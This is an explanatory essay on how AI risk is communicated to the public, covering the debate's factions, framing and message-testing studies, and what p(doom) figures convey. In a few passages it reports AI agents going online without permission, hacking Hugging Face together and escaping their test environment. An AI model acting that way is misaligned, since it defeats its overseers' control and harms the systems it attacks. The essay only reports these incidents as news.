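# Public communication about AI risk, and why people with opposed views often fail to agree

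## Who argues about AI risk, and what counts as agreement

The debate over AI risk is about how much harm artificial intelligence could do, how likely that harm is, and what companies and governments should do about it. Researchers, company heads, politicians, campaigners and voters all take part. The most disputed claim is that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Some people who have studied the matter for years think this is more likely than not. Others with similar training put the chance far below 1%, and long discussion has changed few minds on either side.

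The term "AI risk" covers several different claims, and a person can accept one without having to accept the others. Some concern harm that AI already does, such as biased hiring software, mass surveillance and environmental damage from data centres. Others concern misuse, where people use AI to do damage they could not otherwise do, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Still others concern loss of control, where AI systems pursue something their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct them. At worst, misuse or loss of control might cause human extinction, though humanity could also survive but permanently lose the ability to decide its own future.

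A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%. Someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is informally called their p(doom). Most names for the two sides are insulting, especially "doomer", so we call people who think such a catastrophe fairly likely "concerned" and people who think it very unlikely "sceptical".

### The camps in autumn 2026

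Several news organisations published guides to the factions in September 2026, but they group people differently. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* sorts them by outlook. Effective accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as they can, because they expect it to improve medicine and raise living standards. The tech right agrees, and also fears that regulation would slow American firms and let China overtake them. Its best-known voices include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks.

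Among people concerned about AI risk, the same guide separates "safetyists" from effective altruists. Safetyists are researchers and advocates who warn of catastrophe and call for regulation, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Effective altruists belong to a movement that began with global poverty and now also funds work on AI safety. This division between researchers and funders doesn't work very well. The guide puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the effective altruists, although he clearly fits the description of a safetyist. According to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, he has spent two decades arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity.

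Other groups fit neither side. AI ethicists such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru want society to deal with present harms, and some of them think talk of a future superintelligence (an AI more intelligent than humans in every domain) distracts from them. People who see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, reject both utopian and dystopian stories about it. The populist right, led by Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, worries about jobs, child safety, religious values and the political power of technology firms.

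The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorts people by what they want done about the pace of development. Elon Musk has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent, which makes him concerned by most standards, but he also founded an AI company, xAI. The newspaper lists him among those who have shifted, along with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, sounded calmer by mid-2025, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down. People's policy positions are a poor guide to how likely they think AI is to go badly, and vice versa.

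Experts also disagree about AI risk. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but according to The Standard he has spent years dismissing their warnings as overblown. Surveys of AI researchers find a similar range of views. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, have also joined the debate.

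### From a specialists' argument to a public one

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". For decades afterwards, discussion of the argument was confined to specialists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length online in 2008 whether such an explosion would be sudden, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wider readership. The same worry partly motivated OpenAI's founding in 2015, since some of its backers, including Elon Musk, did not trust Google with the technology.

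ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, brought the argument to a mass audience. Hinton and Bengio began warning the public over the following months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems, and thousands signed it. The one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman signed came out that May. Andreessen argued the other side that year in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", where he listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, humans will go extinct.

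A year later the subject became front-page news. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had gone online without permission. In one case, OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, according to Texas Public Radio. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a global slowdown in a 3,800-word essay. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, but President Trump refused. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, completed on September 20, found that 69 percent had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

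How worried the public appears to be about AI depends a good deal on how pollsters ask. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll two weeks later, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Both figures can be right, because someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in twenty may well be very concerned and still not call the risk high.

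Many voters do not yet favor either party on AI. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trust to do a better job on each of thirteen issues. On AI, 26 percent chose the Democrats, 19 percent the Republicans and 49 percent neither, the highest share for "neither" on any of the issues.

### Why more information may not settle it

People who are confident they are right about AI naturally respond to disagreement by explaining their view again, more clearly. This assumes that people disagree with experts because they lack information, and that better information will change their minds. Researchers who study science and the public call this assumption the deficit model. Either side in the AI debate can hold it. A concerned researcher may suppose that sceptics have not read the arguments, and a sceptical engineer may suppose that worried people do not know how the software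 works. The deficit model makes a testable prediction, as Boston Review's *The Inflated Promise of Science Education* points out, and two decades of evidence have gone against it. Efforts to teach the public more science have not reliably produced wider support for science.

The best-known case against it comes from *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, a 1992 paper by the British sociologist Brian Wynne, which reports interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England. Rain had deposited radioactive caesium there after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area and confidently said the ban would last three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely.

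The scientists had used a model developed for alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. But Cumbria's uplands are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the lambs kept eating it. The scientists also penned sheep on fenced plots to test whether a mineral, bentonite, would reduce the contamination. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition behind fences and that this would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. The Sellafield nuclear complex was next door, and the authorities had kept secret much about a 1957 reactor fire there.

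Farmers who doubted the next official statement therefore had evidence for their doubts, and a leaflet about caesium would not have answered them. Wynne concluded that people judge a message about risk together with the institution that issues it. He also argued that trust itself grows out of social relationships and identities. The farmers felt that the scientists had not recognised them as specialists in their own work.

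This is one case study of one community, and the farmers' distrust is easy to admire because the experts happened to be wrong. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) reviewed a quarter-century of research and accepted the critique of the deficit model as an attack on a common-sense belief among experts, but objected that scholars had turned it into a case against surveys, as if anyone who measures public opinion must believe in the deficit model. Critics also coined the term "deficit model" to describe other people's views. Nerlich (2017) went back to the documents of the 1980s and found no denigration of the public in 1985, the year of the Royal Society report that Wynne treats as a product of scientists' anxiety about public ignorance. She counts a 1988 article by Robin Millar and Wynne among the earliest discussions of the idea.

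The deficit model looks hopeless as a general explanation of disagreement among AI experts, since nobody can explain the quarrel between LeCun and Hinton by saying that one of them doesn't know about neural networks. Wynne's point about institutions clearly applies to the public, though. When CBS News (2026) asked Americans in May, "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?", 78 percent said yes to "Give themselves more power" and 71 percent said yes to "Make scientific and medical advancements". In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A warning or a reassurance from one of those leaders reaches people who already hold these opinions. The farmers Wynne studied could check official advice against their own flocks within weeks, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way, so people probably rely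 more on their judgement of who is speaking.

### Four things a discussion can achieve

If information does not guarantee agreement, it matters what kind of agreement a discussion is meant to produce. People use "agreement" to mean at least four different results.

Agreement can mean convergence, the movement of two people's credences towards each other, but this can be hard to measure. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.2%, and the first drops to 10% while the second stays put. The gap has roughly halved, from 19.8 percentage points to 9.8, yet the first still thinks catastrophe is fifty times as likely as the second does. Their remaining disagreement doesn't prove that either of them reasoned badly. They may have had different priors, which are their credences before seeing a given piece of evidence, or they may disagree about its likelihood ratio,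 which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

A discussion can also leave each side able to state the other's view, including its premises, which are the statements an argument relies on, stated or not. The natural way to test a summary is to ask the opponent whether they accept it. The two sides can also agree on a list of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the main dispute. Some opponents go on to design and carry out a test or study of their disagreement together, which is called an adversarial collaboration. Finally, the two sides may agree on what to do.

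An invented example shows how loosely these are connected. Maureen and Pavel sit on a committee that will vote on a bill to license large AI models. Maureen thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20%, and Pavel thinks it is 0.2%. Here are four ways their week might go.

- A colleague they both like remarks over dinner that sensible people say about 5%, and both drift towards it. Neither could explain the other's reasons and they have found no crux. They still vote on opposite sides, because Pavel thinks licences would protect the biggest firms.
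- Each writes out the other's case so well that the other signs it. Their credences and votes stay where they were, and neither can name anything that would change them.
- A clerk asks each of them separately what would change their mind, and both name the same question: can developers detect an AI system that behaves well only during tests? Neither has any idea why the other expects the answer they do. Nothing else moves.
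- Both vote for an amendment that makes companies report serious accidents. Maureen hopes for early warning of a loss of control, while Pavel is thinking of constituents who lost money to AI fraud. Extinction never came up.

The dinner is a reason to question whether convergence should be the goal. Maureen and Pavel shifted their positions because of a remark about what other people think, and nothing in that remark brought either of them closer to the truth.

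Polls show something like the amendment. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans favour making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. In the ABC News poll, 33 percent see a high risk of extinction. If the two samples are comparable, at least half of adults want the standards without rating extinction a high risk.

This kind of agreement can be limited, though. Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same conference in Washington in September 2026 to call for significant restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace and China cut off from American AI altogether.

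## How the framing of a message changes what the public thinks

A campaigner who wanted to win over both Bannon's audience and Sanders's would have to choose which dangers of AI to talk about. Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, and it can change people's opinions without giving them different facts. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) summarises the theory, taken from a 1993 article by Robert Entman, that the way someone presents an issue shapes how people interpret it and which responses seem appropriate. For example, paying for retraining sounds sensible if the message is mainly about AI taking jobs, but irrelevant if it is about human extinction.

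Researchers also use "framing" in a narrower sense, to mean wording the same fact differently. "This software finds 90 of every 100 tumours" and "this software misses 10 of every 100 tumours" give the same information. By contrast, a writer who describes the patients the software has helped, or asks who pays when it gets a diagnosis wrong, is stressing a different aspect of it. The distinction matters when opinions change, because new wording alone gives readers no new reason to change their minds, while a message that stresses something they had never thought about may have taught them something.

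### How a framing experiment works

Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 people and tosses a coin for each one. On heads, the person reads that AI may take millions of jobs, and on tails, that it may cause human extinction. Everyone then rates a law to license large AI models from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). If the jobs group averages 5.2 and the extinction group averages 4.9, the estimated effect of reading about jobs rather than extinction is 0.3 points. Because a coin decided who read which message, the groups should differ only by chance in age, politics and other traits, and statisticians can calculate how big a gap chance alone would tend to produce.

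This design can't show which message changed people's views. The jobs message may have raised support while the extinction message had no effect, or the extinction message may have lowered it while the jobs message had no effect. To tell which, the researcher needs a control group that reads no message. Some researchers also ask people's views beforehand and compare how much each group changed. A before-and-after change in a single group is weaker evidence, since people may answer differently the second time for reasons unrelated to what they read.

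The researcher also has to decide which effect of a message to measure. A message might make people more worried, more willing to sign a petition, more supportive of a law, or better informed about how AI works. These effects often don't occur together, though campaigners tend to talk as if they do.

### Human-like language and the "Doomsday" packet

Newspapers often write that an AI system "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Critics have complained for years that such words lead readers to overestimate what the software can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this complaint in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and recommendation systems, and made two versions of each that differed in little but wording. One version said that nobody fully understands how language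 models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The final sample was 815 Americans who had passed a reading test. Each read one packet of articles and answered questions about AI before and after.

The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 outcomes, including whether humans risk losing control of AI, who is to blame when AI does harm, and whether AI will match human doctors. When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

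To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave 97 of the participants a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't, was 147,324 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing.

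The finding about society is the more solid. The researchers asked about society in the same words both times, but they used different questions about safety testing before and after, always in the same order. If the later questions happened to invite gloomier answers, that alone could produce a drop. (The comparison between wordings doesn't have this problem, since both groups answered the same questions.)

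Even after people had read several articles about disaster, it was unclear whether they had become more likely to agree that humans could lose control of AI. They viewed AI more negatively in general, but may not have accepted the specific claim that people concerned about AI most want them to consider. There were only 97 readers, and a larger group might show a shift.

Reading about AI that "thinks" every day for ten years might still affect people in ways that a single study session can't reveal. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) suggests that human-like language may make speculative dangers feel vivid, but leaves its causal role for further research. For now, writers who don't want to mislead the public should probably worry more about which facts to include than about the verb "think".

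### Concern and trust

Stories about individual people can raise concern about AI risks a little more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of this that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. For this early study, the researchers used ChatGPT in June 2023 to draft stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

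Concern rose whichever story people read, but it rose slightly more, by 0.06 points, after the single-victim versions. Participants also rated those versions as more vivid, and the difference in concern disappeared once the researchers controlled for vividness. Vividness may therefore explain the difference, but the researchers didn't test this directly by varying vividness on its own.

This is awkward for people who worry about extinction, because extinction has no victims yet. Stories about hypothetical victims may still work, though. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports.

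Framing also affects trust in AI, at least under some conditions. Silva Luna and colleagues at the University of Augsburg ran two experiments in Germany in August 2025. In one, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. Some read a version that stressed progress, such as the benefits to society, while others read one that stressed risk, including uncertainty, possible harm and who would be accountable. Readers of the progress version trusted the AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale. There was no neutral version, so it's unclear whether the progress version raised trust or the risk version lowered it.

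The figure of 0.43 also applies only to articles that described the chatbot in plain terms. The framing gap nearly disappeared among readers whose articles stressed the chatbot's warmth, or its precision and objectivity. The published coefficients imply a gap of 0.03 points for the warm chatbot and −0.05 for the precise one. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that these descriptions reassured people who had read about risks and were redundant for people who had read about progress.

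In their other experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, again in a progress or a risk version, and then chatted with a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The article's framing had no reliable direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. People who read the progress version were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, but this indirect effect added only about 0.05 points of trust. Either the effect of the framing wore off within minutes or it didn't carry over to a different subject.

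In the article experiment, people's existing relationship with AI mattered much more than the article they read. Each extra point on an index of their attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it went with 0.76 points more trust in AI as a source of scientific information. Someone could trust a chatbot to explain a medical study and still fear what its successors might do. But if one article matters so much less than a reader's existing view of chatbots, it seems unlikely that one article could close a hundredfold gap over the risk of extinction.

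### Willingness to act

Campaigners usually want the public to act as well as worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

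Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't say that they like everything. But a respondent who found all 18 messages stirring would still have had to reject one in every question, so the ranking can't show that talk of extinction puts people off, or even that it fails to move them. And with three messages per theme, one clumsy message can lower a whole theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of a message in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Better-written messages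 might have raised extinction's score too.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to things they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. They also discuss an obvious counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did influence public opinion. They answer that its viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

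They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they openly want to mobilise the public for stronger rules. But they write that warnings of mortal danger had moved them, so the ranking went against their own experience.

A randomised British trial had a similar result for extinction. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran it in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post from that summer by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives the main figures. Each participant read about one kind of harm from AI and said how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the top harm, in which case 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers were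 willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure isn't broken down by message, so it doesn't show which message persuaded them. Social Change Lab planned eight conditions each for Britain and the United States in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal for experiments of this kind.

The six themes in the American test did not include environmental damage, the strongest competitor to jobs. That omission may partly explain why jobs came first there, or Americans and Britons may differ. Extinction came last in both countries, which is harder to attribute to either explanation.

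The harm that most people worry about isn't necessarily the one they'll act on. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Yet in the British trial, jobs moved people to act more than relationships did, and the environment moved them far more than either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues similarly noticed that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

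The forum post also compares actual turnout. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest yet, in London in February 2026. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison is a much weaker argument than the trial, because signing a petition takes a minute while a march takes most of a day, and because the Pennsylvanians had a specific building to stop.

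### Support for a policy

People can want AI regulated without fearing that it will destroy them, as the polls on safety standards and extinction suggested. The research firm Engagious found the same in dial tests, in which people turn a dial while listening to a script to show which lines they like. It tested conservative and liberal men and women on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

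The part of the script about catastrophic risk was harder to make persuasive. In July it relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. By August the details of the Hugging Face hack had come out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change made the script much more persuasive, and that warnings about future dangers no longer sounded like scaremongering.

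The frame may not explain the difference between the July and August responses, because the August participants also learned a relevant new fact. A person who thinks AI agents never break out of their test environments ought to change their mind on hearing that some did. Engagious also made other changes to the script between the rounds. For instance, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and added an open acknowledgement that the whole thing sounds like science fiction. Nobody assigned people at random to the July or August version.

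Engagious doesn't give the number of participants in its published findings. It also names no client, so readers can't tell who paid for the research, but the purpose is fairly plain because Engagious recommends a "compelling narrative" in favour of safety rules. Engagious also tested a script against regulation and found the arguments weak. That script promised huge gains in health, food production and the economy, and "infinitely patient" AI tutors for children. A sceptic such as Narayanan would probably not have written anything so utopian, so a fairer test would have let sceptics write their own script.

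*UK Compass* reports that in British dial tests of five policy messages, the strongest ones identified who was responsible, what choice those people were making, what was at stake and what to do about it. A warning that superintelligence might kill everyone covers the stakes but often leaves out the rest.

### Accurate understanding

Unlike the campaign research, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) aimed to help the public understand what AI is and how it can reproduce social biases. The institute is an American think tank that advises non-profit organisations on communication. Its research involved 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Of these studies, this one is closest in design to a textbook experiment. The three surveys tested 32 short messages in total, and each survey included a control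 group that answered the questions without reading a message.

The messages shifted people's beliefs by small amounts. Among people told that AI "amplifies" society's biases, agreement that AI is unbiased was about 4 percent lower than in the control group. Describing the people who choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results made readers 4 to 6 percent less likely to think that AI doesn't need humans. Calling AI an "echo" of social bias had little effect by itself, but when the message added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5 percent.

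With 32 messages and five sets of questions, there were roughly 160 comparisons. The institute counted a result as significant if luck alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time, so about eight comparisons would have passed even if no message had any effect. In the published results, people understood bias a little better. The surveys also asked about support for new laws, but none of the four graphs the institute published to back its recommendations shows a change in that support.

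Measuring how well the public understands AI requires deciding which answers are right, and people in the AI debate disagree about that. The institute recommends telling people that AI is a computer program that finds patterns in data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In its interviews and focus groups, this reassured people who had feared that AI might take over. The institute counts that as a success because it regards such fears as a misconception. A concerned researcher would object that the argument for loss of control doesn't depend on consciousness, since a system could competently pursue the wrong goal without being aware of anything. The recommended sentence may well be true, but it reassures people by denying that AI is conscious, which researchers like Hinton and Yudkowsky don't need to claim.

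Some of the answer key is also dated. The survey counted "AI does not need human input" as a mistake, which was reasonable in 2022. People who have since read about AI agents carrying out long tasks on their own could reasonably ask what counts as input. The item about biased data is less dated.

### Which harm to mention first

These results add to a dispute among people who want AI regulated over whether to lead with the harm that moves the public or the one they think is most serious.

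The argument for starting with jobs and children is partly about attention. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people rank AI low among public problems, and that politicians can safely ignore problems voters rank low. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 statement on extinction, but rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager who had talked to a chatbot. Starting with present harms also widens the coalition. One reader replied to the forum post that extinction risk is "massively overblown", and that a movement about visible harms would be worth joining, but one about extinction would not.

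The case for this approach depends on laws against everyday harms also helping with catastrophic ones. Outrage over a child's death might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and a regulator with those powers could use them against larger dangers. The forum post describes a precedent from Britain, where the death of the teenager Molly Russell started a debate about harmful posts that led to the Online Safety Act, a much broader law that ministers keep extending. But Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign might stall at age limits for chatbots, and the post's author says it is unproven that action on everyday harms would lead to controls on the most advanced systems. The message tests can't settle the disagreement, which is about what legislators would do years later, because they measured what people would do after reading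 a few sentences.

People who prefer to lead with extinction can say that the remedy has to match the danger. Taxes and retraining might solve unemployment while companies go on building more powerful systems. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could kill everyone wants those companies to stop or slow down, and it's hard to explain why without mentioning extinction. Politicians are also an audience. Even the forum post that argues against leading with extinction reports that ControlAI, a campaign group with a staff of three, used the message to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard event on the subject.

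The claim that talk of extinction has backfired is poorly supported. The forum post cites a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, write that it has held steady at around 60 percent in various polls. Differences in the questions might explain the gap, but neither figure would then be much use for judging a campaign. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, found that messages about extinction did not reduce concern about present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of doomsday, asks why people shouldn't care about both.

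On the evidence so far, a campaigner who needs petition signatures from the general public next month should probably talk about data centres, jobs or children. This is less certain for a whole campaign. The American ranking dates from October 2025, before the Hugging Face hack and the news coverage of September 2026, and messages about extinction might do better now. Engagious suggests a compromise in which the speaker starts with present problems, moves to a real incident, and only then raises catastrophe and the laws that might prevent it. This order includes the speaker's main worry, but some listeners may lose interest before it comes up.

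So far, a message has counted as good if it works. It can also be judged by whether it is representative, meaning that it gives the audience an accurate idea of what the speaker believes and why. A message can work without being representative, even if every sentence in it is true. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present-day harm, "regardless of how common they may be", while noting that vivid examples make people overestimate how often such things happen. That helps a campaigner but misleads a listener who is trying to work out how worried to be. A campaigner can also tailor the harm to the audience, telling conservatives that AI threatens marriage and liberals that it will widen inequality. Both claims might be sincere, but people who heard both could reasonably wonder what the campaigner was really worried about.

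If Maureen, the invented committee member who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, campaigns for her licensing bill by talking only about children and chatbots, she may win votes, but her voters won't know why she wants the bill. Pavel has a similar temptation to tell worried constituents that AI isn't conscious. Many people find that soothing, but his reasons for putting the risk at 0.2% have nothing to do with consciousness. If the two then debated in public, each would be answering arguments that the other didn't rely on.

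## What a stated probability of catastrophe communicates

Maureen and Pavel could drop the stories about children and chatbots and tell voters only their numbers, 20% and 0.2%. Voters would know which of them was more worried, but not what either expected to happen, by when, or on what evidence. People in the AI debate have exchanged such numbers for years. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* traces the term p(doom) to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Yudkowsky with making it popular. The term went mainstream in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, backed Jacob Coxon's warning with a figure. In a post quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

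### Event, deadline and conditions

Other people have said "10%" and meant something else. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10% for human extinction, with no deadline. Dario Amodei's much-quoted 10 to 25% covers more than extinction. In the interview, reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he talked about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He included harm that people, organisations and states might cause, as well as failures of the AI itself. A world war fought with AI weapons would presumably count, even if most people survived it. Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his figure straight after a sentence about extinction risk, although it warns that people define "doom" differently.

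The event can be much smaller than that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. A catastrophe here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

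Leaving out the time period removes just as much information. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance per decade would add up to about 65% over a century, while a 10% chance per century would be about 1% per decade. The real risk probably isn't constant, but the two claims are clearly very different.

Deadlines also change as people repeat them. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which means by 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the article, but the summary above it changes the deadline to "this decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic and moves the deadline to the next World Cup, in 2030. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but the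 Los Angeles Times quotes no percentage from him. The Irish Times therefore combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. A 10% risk over less than four years implies more than twice the yearly risk of 10% over a decade.

A stated probability also depends on the conditions the forecaster assumes. The Delphi experts gave the answers above on the assumption that the world would carry on as usual. When they assumed instead that governments and companies would take practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expected about as many authoritarian states among the ten largest economies in 2040 as now. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian.

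Most people who state a p(doom) mention no conditions, so listeners supply their own. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some low forecasts surely allow for governments banning or restricting the technology. It would be a mistake to cite those forecasts as evidence that governments needn't act. High forecasts can have the opposite condition built in. The organisers of the Harvard event borrowed a question from a survey of AI researchers but added the word "unimpeded". In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they list that word among the possible reasons why their audience started at a median of 50% when the researchers' median was 5%. (The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on existential risk.)

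### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The survey they borrowed from produced the best-known numbers in the debate. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each person answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, about how good or bad the results would be, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

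| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" results, such as extinction, if machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

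The gap between median and mean comes from a minority of very high answers. If five people answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%, as in the first row. A concerned writer can therefore report that AI researchers put the risk at 16%, while a sceptical writer can report 5%, and both will be quoting the same survey correctly.

In the second row, the group asked the narrower question gave higher probabilities than the group asked the broader one. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw two versions of the question, but the same thing had happened in 2022. The words "inability to control" probably brought a particular story to mind, and people tend to find a story more believable when it includes a cause.

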